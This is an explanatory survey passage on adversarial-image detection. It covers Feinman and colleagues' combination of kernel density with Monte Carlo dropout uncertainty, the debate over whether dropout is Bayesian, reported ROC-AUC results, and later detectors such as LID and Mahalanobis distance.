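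Suppose a class has only three training images and the bandwidth is 1. If their features lie at distances 1, 1 and 2 from those of a new image, the contributions are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.02, and the score is about 0.75. For a second image at distances 3, 3 and 4, the score is about 0.00025. The distances are two or three times as large, but the score is about 3,000 times smaller. Feinman's density detector uses the negative logarithm of the score, which is 0.3 for the first image and 8.3 for the second, and flags an image if this value is too high.

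The textbook estimate divides the sum by the number of training images in the class. Feinman's formula leaves out this division, which matters only if some classes have many more images than others.

The bandwidth σ affects the estimate considerably. With σ = 3, the two images in the example score 2.4 and 0.9, so a large difference in distance becomes a small difference in density. With σ = 0.3, even the image with close neighbours scores only 0.00003. The estimate then consists of narrow spikes around the training images, and many harmless new images would fall into the gaps between them. A larger training set leaves smaller gaps and so allows a smaller bandwidth.

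Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the bandwidth that makes the training data most probable under the estimate. This works only if each point is left out of its own score. Otherwise, because each point is at distance zero from itself, the narrowest bandwidth always scores highest.

To check the idea, Feinman and colleagues ran BIM on a few MNIST digits. After every step they computed two densities, one for the digit's true class and one for the wrong class that the network eventually chose. The true-class density fell while the wrong-class density rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the predicted label changed. The researchers had expected this because they pictured the image leaving its own class's region and moving towards the wrong class's region without reaching it.

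The experiment supports the first part of that picture better than the second. The logits are weighted sums of the features, so an attacker can hardly raise the logit for 8 without making the features more like those of an 8. Almost any successful attack should therefore raise the density for the wrong class. The detector depends on the density staying below the level typical of genuine 8s, and a few digits under one attack cannot show that it always does. If an attacker moves the features in among those of genuine 8s, the density looks normal.

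### Uncertainty from a Gaussian process

A density score depends on where an image lies but not on how firmly the training data determine its label. To measure the latter, Feinman and colleagues use Bayesian models, which they introduce with the Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting functions to data.

A Gaussian process starts with a collection of functions that might relate inputs to outputs, some more plausible in advance than others. Each observation rules out the functions that do not fit it. At a new input, the prediction is the average of the remaining functions' values, and the uncertainty is their variance. This variance is small near the observations and can grow farther away.

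Feinman and colleagues show a one-dimensional example in which two test points are equally far from their nearest training points but have very different uncertainties. A small calculation shows how this can happen. If a new input has two training examples, each at distance 1, its density score with a bandwidth of 1 is 0.74 however the examples are arranged. For a Gaussian process with a common smoothness assumption and a variance of 1 before it has seen any data, the variance falls to 0.35 if the examples lie on opposite sides of the new input. It falls only to 0.63 if they lie at practically the same spot, because the second example adds almost no information to the first.

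### From dropout to a Bayesian approximation

A Bayesian neural network applies the same idea to weights. Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, but many other sets would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian network keeps all of them, each weighted by its plausibility, and averages their predictions:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | data) dω

Here ω (omega) is one complete set of weights, and the posterior p(ω | data) is the plausibility of that set given the training data. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size.

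Variational inference is a way round this. It replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(ω) and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Minimising it turns out to be the same as minimising

−Σ ∫ q(ω) log p(yₙ | xₙ, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

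The sum over training examples is small if networks drawn from q give the correct labels high probability. The KL term is small if q is close to the prior p(ω), which describes how plausible each set of weights was before training.

Gal and Ghahramani noticed that a particular choice of q turns this expression into one that practitioners were already minimising. For each layer, they take a fixed table of weights and multiply each column by a random 0 or 1. A column of zeros removes all the connections from one unit, so each draw from q is a network with some of its units switched off. Sampling from q is identical to performing dropout (*Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, 2015).

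They estimate each integral in the sum with a single random draw, which leaves −log p(yₙ | xₙ, ω̂ₙ), where ω̂ₙ is the set of weights drawn for example n. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss after one pass with dropout. They approximate the KL term by a constant times the sum of the squared weights. This is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Together the two terms make up the usual training objective for a network with dropout and weight decay.

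On this account, people who had trained networks in this way were already doing approximate Bayesian inference. This is the justification for treating the spread between dropout passes as uncertainty, a method known as Monte Carlo dropout. Gal and Ghahramani state the result for networks of any depth and any non-linearity, as long as dropout comes before every layer of weights. Such a network approximates a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model in which the output of one Gaussian process becomes the input of the next.

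Gal and Ghahramani tested dropout as a measure of uncertainty on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, using networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units. Far beyond the last measurement, a network with dropout switched off confidently predicted a value that made no sense. With dropout left on, the prediction was no better, but its spread grew with distance from the data. The spread kept increasing with ReLU units but stayed bounded with tanh units, whose outputs level off.

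For classification, they rotated an image of the digit 1 in twelve steps and ran each version through a digit-recognition network 100 times. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For the two images labelled 5, the softmax outputs varied widely between passes, so a single pass could have given a confident answer that the next contradicted.

### The variance score

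Feinman and colleagues ran each image through the network T = 50 times with dropout on. For each class, they computed the variance of the 50 softmax outputs:

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σ ŷₜ)²

ŷₜ is the probability that the network gives the class on pass t. The first term is the average of the squares and the second is the square of the average. The detector averages the result over all classes to get one number per image. Gal and Ghahramani's full formula also has a constant for noise in the data, which Feinman and colleagues set to zero. A constant would not have changed the order of the scores anyway.

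Suppose half the passes through a two-class classifier give (0.9, 0.1) and the other half give (0.1, 0.9). The average for each class is 0.5 and the average square is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, so the variance for each class is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. If all 50 passes give (0.99, 0.01), the variance is 0, even if the correct answer is the second class. The score measures whether the random networks agree, so it can't detect an error they all share.

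The variance would also be 0 if all 50 passes gave (0.5, 0.5). In this respect the score behaves like a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and Smith and Gal later showed that it approximates mutual information.

Fifty passes seem to be enough for most purposes. Gal and Ghahramani got a reasonable estimate from 10. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for two-class problems, used 200 passes and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. Rare disagreement is harder to catch because if only 2% of the random networks would give a different answer, 50 passes miss all of them about 36% of the time.

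Feinman's networks also differ from the ones in the derivation. The derivation needs weight decay, which stands in for the prior, but Feinman and colleagues trained without it because they considered dropout a strong enough regulariser. They also did not put dropout before every layer. Their MNIST network dropped units only after its last pooling layer and after the next fully connected layer, so the earlier convolutional layers, which detect strokes and edges, were the same on every pass. The variance therefore reflects uncertainty about how to interpret those features, but not about whether they are the right ones. This is a common way to use dropout in convolutional networks, and Gal and Ghahramani did much the same in their digit experiment, but it makes the score a looser approximation to Bayesian uncertainty than the theorem implies.

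### Why use both signals

An image far from every genuine 8 should get a low density score, however the network classifies it. Density is less useful for an image moved only just across the boundary, because it is close to both the 3s and the 8s and so has plenty of neighbours. Feinman and colleagues expected dropout to help with these images. Near a boundary, switching off a few units can change the predicted class, so the passes should disagree.

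The softmax function strengthens this effect. Suppose that dropout moves the gap between two logits up or down by 1. If the gap is 0 on average, the probability of the first class swings between 0.27 and 0.73, with a variance of 0.053. If the gap averages 6, the probability swings only between 0.993 and 0.999, and the variance is more than 6,000 times smaller, even though the random networks' logits vary equally in both cases. The score is therefore sensitive to disagreement close to a boundary but barely responds to it far away. An attacker who keeps changing the image after its label has changed moves it into the region where the score barely responds.

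Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of BIM that show this. One stopped as soon as the network mislabelled the image, and the other continued for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. They then compared each adversarial image with its original:

| Version of BIM | MNIST: variance rose | MNIST: density fell | CIFAR-10: variance rose | CIFAR-10: density fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the first wrong label | 99.2% | 98.0% | 83.4% | 76.4% |
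| Continued past it | 60.7% | 90.5% | 4.0% | 98.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the longer attack raised the variance in only 4.0% of cases, so a detector using variance alone would have rated nearly all of these adversarial images as no more suspicious than the originals. But density fell in 98.8% of cases, which made up for the failure of variance here.

The density figures fit the geometric picture less well. On MNIST, density fell somewhat less often when the attack continued, as one would expect if the image were approaching the wrong class's region. On CIFAR-10 it fell more often, which suggests that the attack pushed the features past that region into empty space. This can happen because BIM's objective is only to increase the loss, and nothing in it keeps the features near those of genuine examples.

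Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores with logistic regression, which learns a weight for each. The combination detected attacks better than either score alone. Neither signal offers an obvious way to detect an image in a pocket, near the genuine 8s and far from the boundary, because its density is high and the passes agree.

### Whether dropout is Bayesian

The argument for the variance score depends on a Bayesian interpretation of Monte Carlo dropout that researchers have disputed for years. A detector can work without a correct posterior, as long as the variance is larger on adversarial images than on harmless ones. Some of the objections concern only the mathematics of the derivation, while others give reason to doubt that the variance is large where it should be.

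Ghahramani himself co-wrote one objection to the mathematics. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) points out that the KL divergence in the derivation is undefined. This is because dropout makes q put all its probability on a finite number of exact weight settings, and the prior, a smooth bell curve, gives each of those settings a probability of zero.

Gal and Ghahramani knew of the difficulty and added a little random noise to each setting. Gal later proposed replacing the continuous weights with a fine grid of values instead. Hron and colleagues proved that both fixes lead to the same objective as the noise shrinks and the grid gets finer, after subtracting a quantity that grows without limit but is the same for every q of this kind. They call the result the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients match those of the objective Gal and Ghahramani used, so the training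 procedure does not need to change. Hron and colleagues still consider the main open question to be whether that procedure finds a sensible approximation to the posterior.

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue that MC dropout is not Bayesian. They fitted a model with ten weights to data from a known function. Dropout can switch each weight on or off, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models, none of them the true one. The dropout approximation therefore gave the true model a probability of zero, while a bell curve fitted over the weights gave it a positive probability density.

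That test is too strict, since any finite collection of models would fail it, including an ensemble of separately trained networks, and a collection can be useful without containing the exact truth. Their other point is more damaging. Training fits one set of weights, and all the other models come from setting some of those weights to zero. Which weights are zeroed is random, with probabilities that are fixed before training and not learned from the data. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest that dropout changes the Bayesian model by adding a prior belief that many weights are zero, and then samples from that prior without updating it.

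Whether Monte Carlo dropout is Bayesian depends partly on what one means by the word. In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wilson (2020) argues that a method is Bayesian because it averages over many possible models instead of picking the best one, not because it uses a prior or Bayes' rule. Monte Carlo dropout averages over models, so it has at least the right form by this standard. But Wilson's argument is about Bayesian deep learning in general, and averaging over models doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones to average over.

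A real posterior also narrows as evidence accumulates. For someone with no prior opinion about a coin's bias, the posterior should have a standard deviation of about 0.13 after 7 heads in 10 tosses, and about 0.014 after 700 heads in 1,000. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a lemma showing that dropout can fail to narrow in this way. If every training example appears many times instead of once, the dropout distribution stays exactly the same. The paper calls the lemma "somewhat contrived", and real datasets do not grow by exact copying. But the lemma still shows that the amount of randomness comes from the dropout rate, which does not depend on the data.

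Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, had already accepted that a fixed dropout rate is a problem. With a fixed rate, a network can reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, and it cannot shrink them far without fitting the data badly. They therefore let training choose the rate. Dropout switches units on or off, and such a switch has no gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation that takes values between 0 and 1. The prior pushes the dropout rate towards 0.5, and more data push it towards 0.

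They tested this on points scattered around a straight line. With 10 training points, the learned rates were close to 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty was lower too. This answers the objection for networks that learn their dropout rate, but not for Feinman's, which used a rate of 0.5 throughout, whatever the dataset.

The dropout rate has a large direct effect on the score. If a unit adds an amount c to a logit whenever it is on, dropping it with probability r gives that contribution a variance of c² · r(1 − r), which is 0.25c² at a rate of 0.5 and 0.09c² at 0.1. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) shows, in theory and by experiment, that the uncertainty depends on both the dropout rate and the size of the value the network is trained to predict. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), a rate of 0.1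 worked best for every network trained on CIFAR-10 but performed badly on ImageNet, where the researchers had to use 0.05.

Practitioners commonly choose the dropout rate by accuracy. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), which still presents Monte Carlo dropout as a form of Bayesian inference that takes little computation, tried a range of rates and chose 12.5% because it gave the most accurate classifier. That rate may not give the most informative spread of predictions. Changing the rate also changes what the network learns, so there is no reason to expect a detector's ranking of images to stay the same. If the change only multiplied every score by the same factor, adjusting the detector's threshold would compensate for it.

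A more serious problem for detection is that the spread can fail to rise where there are no data. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The variance of the output under dropout is a sum of terms that are each flat on one side and curve upwards on the other, and such a sum can never bulge upwards between two points. If the variance is 0.01 at each of two clusters of training data, it is at most 0.01 everywhere on the straight line between them, however wide the gap and however the network is trained or tuned.

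The problem comes from dropout, not from Bayesian networks in general. Foong and colleagues ran a slower but much more accurate sampling method on the same kind of network and found markedly more uncertainty in the gap than near the data, while dropout was as confident in the gap as anywhere else. They also proved that a second hidden layer removes the limit, because for any continuous pattern of predictions and variances, some deeper dropout network can approximate it arbitrarily closely. But training has to find that network, and in their experiments deeper networks often showed a similar lack of uncertainty between clusters.

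Feinman's MNIST network is deep, but the part that dropout makes random is shallow, with one hidden layer on top of fixed convolutional features. Dropout also removes some of those features, and Foong and colleagues prove only a weaker limit for that case. Their theorems also concern raw outputs, before softmax. Softmax magnifies small differences between dropout samples near a class boundary, so the variance of the probabilities can still rise between two classes. That would help detect adversarial images near the boundary, but not those far beyond it.

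Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, looked for the same effect in networks with two hidden layers. They fitted a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network and a dropout network to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve, with a gap in the middle. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the spread of the dropout network's predictions stayed about the same everywhere. A similar test in two dimensions, with a circular hole in the data, gave the same result, even though the dropout network's predictions inside the hole were badly wrong.

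This contradicts what Gal and Ghahramani saw in the carbon dioxide data from Mauna Loa, where the spread did grow. The networks were very different: the one-dimensional test used 32 units per layer, and the Mauna Loa test used 1,024. Neither experiment involved classifying images, and Djupskås and colleagues say it would take more experiments to reject the method altogether. Still, Feinman's detector relies on the spread growing away from the data, and that growth appears to depend on details of the network that nobody chose with detection in mind.

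In *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, Li and Gal (2017) criticize standard dropout, saying that variational inference can severely underestimate uncertainty. They replace the KL divergence with another measure of closeness that avoids this problem. With the new training objective, they could tell adversarial images from ordinary ones by the network's uncertainty.

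Smith and Gal then mapped where a standard dropout network's uncertainty goes wrong. They trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress each MNIST digit to two numbers, which gave it a position on a plane. They turned points from all over the plane back into images and measured the dropout network's uncertainty about each one. The uncertainty was sensible close to the real digits, but farther out there were holes where the network was confident about meaningless images, including a shapeless blot that it labelled a 2.

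Smith and Gal attribute the holes to the crude approximation. The KL divergence penalises q heavily for including weights that are implausible under the posterior and only lightly for leaving out plausible ones, so q tends to settle around one good set of weights and leave out the others. This makes the network overconfident in some regions, which an attack algorithm can exploit. Smith and Gal trained several dropout networks from different starting weights and pooled their passes, which removed some of the holes, but they warn that even an ensemble may not capture the true posterior.

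## How well Feinman's detector did against attackers unaware of it

Feinman and colleagues tested their detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Every attack targeted the classifier alone, as if the attacker did not know about the detector.

### From clean image to alarm

They altered only test images that the network labelled correctly, since an attacker gains nothing by altering one it already mislabels. The attacks they used were FGSM, BIM, JSMA and the L0 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W). The two versions of BIM compared earlier are called BIM-A, which stops at the first wrong label, and BIM-B, which continues well past it.

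The released code, *detecting adversarial samples*, gives the settings. Both versions come from a single run of 50 steps. BIM-A keeps the image from the first step at which the network mislabels it, and BIM-B keeps the image from the last step. On CIFAR-10, each step moves a pixel value by 0.005 on the 0-to-1 scale, up to a limit of 0.05. A pixel can reach its limit in ten steps, and BIM-B uses the remaining steps to find combinations of pixel changes with a higher loss. Based on the average L2 distances in the paper, BIM-A changed a typical CIFAR-10 pixel value by about 2 levels out of 255 and BIM-B by about 10. The network correctly labelled fewer than 1% of the images from either version, and at most about 7% of those from any other attack.

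For each adversarial image, Feinman and colleagues made a noisy image with a change of about the same size. To match FGSM and BIM, they added random noise with the same average L2 distance. JSMA and C&W push some pixels to their darkest or brightest value, so to match those attacks the team pushed an equal number of randomly chosen pixels to these extremes. The harmless class consisted of the original and noisy images.

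Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) used the same design in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They explained that networks have to cope with random noise, so a detector should not treat a noisy image as an attack. The noisy images also show whether a signal responds to the direction of a change or only to its size. On MNIST, 99.5% of BIM-A images had a higher dropout variance than their noisy counterparts, but on CIFAR-10 only 68.2% of FGSM images did.

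Noise can also make the network misclassify images, which complicates the scoring. On SVHN, it reduced accuracy from 92.2% to 79.2%. If the detector flags one of these misclassified noisy images, that counts as a false alarm, although a user might want the warning.

Next, Feinman and colleagues computed both signals for every image and standardised them, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation so that the two were on a common scale. A logistic regression then combined them:

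p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁u + w₂d)))

Here u is the standardised variance, d is the standardised negative log density, and p is the estimated probability that the image is adversarial. Training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. To train the detector, Feinman and colleagues applied all four attacks to every training image that the network labelled correctly.

### Scores by dataset and attack

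The combined detector had the following ROC-AUC, in per cent:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.57 | 72.23 | 89.04 |
| BIM-A | 97.23 | 81.05 | 82.12 |
| BIM-B | 82.06 | 95.41 | 99.91 |
| JSMA | 98.13 | 91.52 | 91.34 |
| C&W | 97.94 | 92.17 | 92.82 |
| All attacks together | 92.59 | 85.54 | 90.20 |

These are good results for a detector that uses only two numbers computed from an ordinary dropout network, but they are less impressive as the basis for an alarm system. If the scores for adversarial and non-adversarial images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with the overall CIFAR-10 result would catch about 20% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. At the same rate, a detector with the CIFAR-10 result for FGSM would catch about 7%.

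FGSM was hard to detect on CIFAR-10 because it did not raise variance for about a quarter of the images and did not lower density for about 30%. The network was also less accurate on CIFAR-10 than on the digits, so its predictions were probably less certain for many harmless images, which would make an uncertain adversarial image stand out less.

The lowest score on MNIST was for BIM-B. The attacked digit had higher variance than the original in 60.7% of cases but higher variance than the noisy counterpart in only 35.6%, so by this measure the noisy digit usually looked more suspicious. Comparing attacked digits only with the originals would have overstated how well variance reveals the attack.

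### When the attack made the network more certain

Under the BIM-B attack on CIFAR-10, variance rose for only 4.0% of the images, but density fell for 98.8%, and the combined detector scored 95.41%, its best result on that dataset.

Density contributed most to detection, and it was also lower than the noisy counterpart's for 99.1% of the images. The low variance made an alarm less likely, but its effect was limited. Variance can't fall below zero, and it is already close to zero when a network is sure of an ordinary image, so an adversarial image can't be far below average on this signal. The negative log density has no such limit. If the two weights are equal, an image that is half a standard deviation below average in variance but four above average in negative log density still stands out, with a total of 3.5 compared with 0 for an average image.

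A logistic regression could also give variance a negative weight, so that unusual certainty counts as a sign of attack. This would be unlikely if it were trained on all the attacks together, because variance rises under most of them. But the released code builds a separate detector for each attack, and one trained only on BIM-B might well weight variance negatively.

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment and showed that this can happen. On CIFAR-10, their uncertainty-only detector scored 97.32% when trained and tested on BIM-B, but 2.65% when trained on FGSM and tested on BIM-B. A detector with a single signal can learn little more than whether high or low values are suspicious. The two scores add up to almost exactly 100%, as they should if the two detectors rank the images in opposite orders. Ma and colleagues also attribute the low variance to how far BIM-B moves the images past the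 boundary.

The network was therefore abnormally sure about these images, and the detector reached 97.32% by learning this from examples of the attack. Someone who doesn't know which attack to expect doesn't know whether high or low variance indicates one.

### Weak points in the design

The images were small, at most 32 by 32 pixels, and the CIFAR-10 network labelled only 82.6% of unaltered test images correctly. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) trained a network that reached about 93%. A more accurate network might be less uncertain about harmless images, which would help the detector, but it might also be more confident in its mistakes. The experiments cannot show which effect would be larger.

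The choice of images probably makes the detector look better than it is. The released code removes every image that the network mislabelled in its original form, from both the harmless and adversarial classes, which excludes about one image in six on CIFAR-10. A detector in use would encounter such images, and networks are often unsure about images they get wrong, so it would probably flag unaltered images more often than it did in the test.

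Another problem is that Feinman and colleagues set the weights that combine the two signals using the same attacks they used in the test. A user could compute either signal without adversarial examples and set a threshold for it from harmless images alone. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) describes how earlier reviews divided detectors into supervised ones, which learn from adversarial examples, and unsupervised ones, which learn only from normal data. By that division, the signals are unsupervised and the combined detector is supervised.

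Feinman and colleagues had criticised an earlier detector, a small extra network trained on adversarial images, on the grounds that nobody knows how well the training attacks represent future ones. Their own combiner is less exposed to this objection because it learns only two weights and a constant, which leaves little room to memorise an attack. However, they did not report training it on some attacks and testing it on another.

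Feinman and his colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it. Carlini and Wagner found that even when the attacker was unaware of the detector, its density signal detected their attack on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Other researchers soon used the detector as a baseline for their own detectors. Ma and colleagues argued that density doesn't fully describe an image's surroundings. In one illustration, a normal point and an adversarial one have the same density, number of close neighbours and average distance to them, but the neighbours are arranged differently.

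Their alternative is local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a flat disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. If doubling the search distance around an image brings in four times as many neighbours, the data there are roughly two-dimensional. In practice the estimate uses the distances r₁ to rₖ from an image to its k nearest neighbours:

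LID(x) = −1 / ((1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ))

An image on the data manifold should have a low LID because its neighbours lie on the same thin sheet. An image just off the manifold should have neighbours from several sheets, which together fill more dimensions. In the illustration, the estimated LID was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one. The detector computes LID at every layer of the network and combines the values with a logistic regression.

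Ma and colleagues also retested density and dropout uncertainty on networks of their own, with noisy images in the harmless class. On CIFAR-10 they got these ROC-AUC scores, in per cent, training each detector on the attack they tested it on:

| Attack | Density | Uncertainty | Both | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.92 | 70.53 | 70.40 | 82.38 |
| BIM-A | 68.38 | 81.60 | 81.33 | 82.51 |
| BIM-B | 98.70 | 97.32 | 98.90 | 99.78 |
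| JSMA | 85.77 | 87.36 | 88.91 | 95.87 |
| C&W | 91.35 | 91.39 | 93.77 | 98.94 |

The scores for both signals together are close to Feinman's, which suggests the original experiment was sound. But combining the signals helped less than one might expect, since for FGSM and BIM-A it did no better than uncertainty alone.

LID was ahead on every attack, though part of its lead came from training on the same attack it was tested on. When Ma and colleagues trained the detectors only on FGSM, LID's score on C&W fell from 98.94% to 93.32%, while density's fell from 91.35% to 91.22%. LID gives a value for every layer, so a detector trained on it can learn more about an attack than one trained on density, which is a single number.

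Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that LID was ineffective on adversarial examples made from a different network. They also reported limits when the attacker varies the confidence of the attack. The attacker needs no knowledge of the detector in either case.

### Mahalanobis distance

Feinman's density estimate uses straight-line distance, which treats all directions in feature space alike. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced it with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to how much the features normally vary in that direction. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 within a class and another has 0.1, a shift of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance along the first and 25 along the second. An adversarial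 image can therefore stand out even if its features shift only slightly, provided they shift in a direction where they normally vary little.

The detector computes the average features of each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. It scores an image at several layers by its distance from the nearest class average, then weights the scores with a logistic regression.

Lee and colleagues compared their own detector with LID and with a baseline they credit to Feinman. The baseline combined density with the largest softmax probability and did not use dropout, so it isn't quite Feinman's detector. These are their ROC-AUC scores, in per cent, for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. DeepFool is an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary.

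| Attack tested | Attack used in training | Density and softmax | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | BIM | 82.28 | 96.28 | 99.57 |
| BIM | FGSM | 16.16 | 95.38 | 98.91 |
| DeepFool | DeepFool | 81.07 | 88.51 | 91.57 |
| DeepFool | FGSM | 76.80 | 71.86 | 78.06 |
| C&W | C&W | 55.93 | 82.23 | 95.84 |
| C&W | FGSM | 56.30 | 77.53 | 93.90 |

The baseline's drop on BIM after training on FGSM looks like the reversal that Ma and colleagues saw with dropout. On a second network, a DenseNet, the baseline's score fell from 96.80% to 3.10%. A softmax score has the same weakness as dropout variance here, since BIM can make the network extremely confident.

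The table also shows that a detector's score can vary widely depending on who tests it. LID scored 98.94% on C&W in the paper that proposed it and 82.23% in the paper that proposed its rival. Both figures may be right, since the two groups used different networks, but a ranking from a single paper deserves some suspicion.

### Training the network to help the detector

Pang and colleagues kept the density detector but trained the network with a different loss, reverse cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy rewards a high probability for the true class, regardless of how the wrong classes share the rest. Reverse cross-entropy trains the network to give the true class a probability of zero and all the other classes equal probabilities, which is 1/9 each on CIFAR-10. Changing the sign of every logit then turns the network into a normal classifier.

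After this training, the network gives the wrong classes nearly equal probabilities on an ordinary image, and the features of such images occupy a thinner region. An attack that pushes an image just over a boundary usually leaves its true class in second place, well ahead of the rest. The probabilities below the top class are then no longer nearly equal, and the image's features move out of the region. The method barely changed accuracy, with an error rate of 7.02% on CIFAR-10 compared with 7.13% for ordinary training.

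They tested it against unaware attackers on CIFAR-10, and also tried a detector that simply flags low softmax confidence:

| Attack | Confidence, ordinary training | Density, ordinary training | Density, reverse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.5 | 99.7 | 98.0 |
| BIM | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Least-likely-class | 16.4 | 84.2 | 93.9 |
| JSMA | 99.2 | 85.8 | 95.4 |
| C&W | 99.5 | 95.3 | 98.2 |
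| C&W, high confidence | 0.0 | 75.4 | 91.8 |

A score of 0.0 means that practically every adversarial image got a higher confidence than every ordinary one. On plain C&W images, softmax confidence did better than density. Those images sit just across the decision boundary, where the network has low confidence, so almost any detector can catch them. When Pang and colleagues set the attack's κ to 10, the confidence detector dropped from 99.5% to 0.0%, and density under ordinary training dropped from 95.3% to 75.4%. An attacker can change κ without knowing about the detector, so a good score on C&W at its default setting is weak evidence by itself that a detector works.

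Density scored 99.7% on FGSM in Pang's experiment and 64.92% in Ma's, on the same dataset. Pang and colleagues used a better network, counted only successful attacks, and tested noisy images separately. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap.

Some detectors from this period needed neither adversarial examples nor an uncertainty estimate. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) coarsened an image's brightness levels, blurred the image if it was detailed enough, and raised an alarm if the predicted label changed. This relies on the fragility that Kurakin and colleagues had found when they blurred adversarial images. The detector caught 95.00% of 21,673 adversarial images from attackers unaware of it, and 97.81% of its alarms were correct, though the second figure would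 be much lower if attacks were rare.

### Studies from 2025

Researchers still report that uncertainty rises under attack. The attackers in the four studies below used standard methods against a classifier and did not know about the detector, so these results extend Feinman's experiment to new data but not to more capable attackers.

Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets in simulated pictures. They then attacked a picture of a grenade with FGSM and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is essentially BIM from a random starting point. Over 100 dropout passes, the uncertainty was 0.222 for the clean picture, between 0.278 and 0.555 under FGSM, and 2.454 and 5.614 under PGD.

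That seems to contradict the BIM-B result, where a similar attack made the network more certain. But Lekhak and colleagues presumably measured the variance of the raw scores before softmax, since the variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25. When an attack drives the features to extreme values, dropping a unit changes those scores more, even when the probabilities hardly move.

One attacked picture, the grenade, can't establish a detection rate. In another example from Lekhak and colleagues, a noisy picture that the network labelled correctly had an uncertainty of 0.839, higher than that of any FGSM version of the grenade, so a detector based on uncertainty could raise false alarms. They call their work a proof of concept and say that uncertainty may not rise under every attack.

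*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that dropout uncertainty rises sharply when FGSM, BIM or PGD attacks a network that recognises attributes of celebrity faces. It gives no numbers for the rise, so the result can't be compared with earlier ones.

Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, tested a classifier that separates AI-generated images from natural ones and refuses to answer if its uncertainty is too high. The uncertainty score combines dropout, a Gaussian process and measures of how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the weights. Using this score, the classifier rejected about 61% of successful FGSM and PGD attacks, compared with up to 80% using the Gaussian process alone. Adding signals therefore did not help against these attacks, though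 the combined score rarely rejected correct predictions. Yumlembam and colleagues share the doubts described earlier about whether dropout uncertainty reflects how dense the training data are.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square across an image and average the entropy of the network's predictions over all the square's positions. Adversarial images had higher average entropy than their originals. Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, a detector using this measure classified more than 62% of images correctly in most cases and 96.5% at best. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues attribute the higher entropy to adversarial images lying close to a class boundary, so their measure, like dropout variance, may miss images that an attack has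 pushed far beyond the boundary.

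## Which measure of uncertainty separates adversarial inputs

Feinman's detector measures uncertainty by the variance of the model's outputs across dropout passes, while other detectors use the entropy of the prediction. Smith and Gal argued that the choice matters because the same attack can raise one measure and lower another.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a prediction p is

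H(p) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability. It is highest if all classes are equally likely, at 1 bit for two classes and 3.3 bits for ten.

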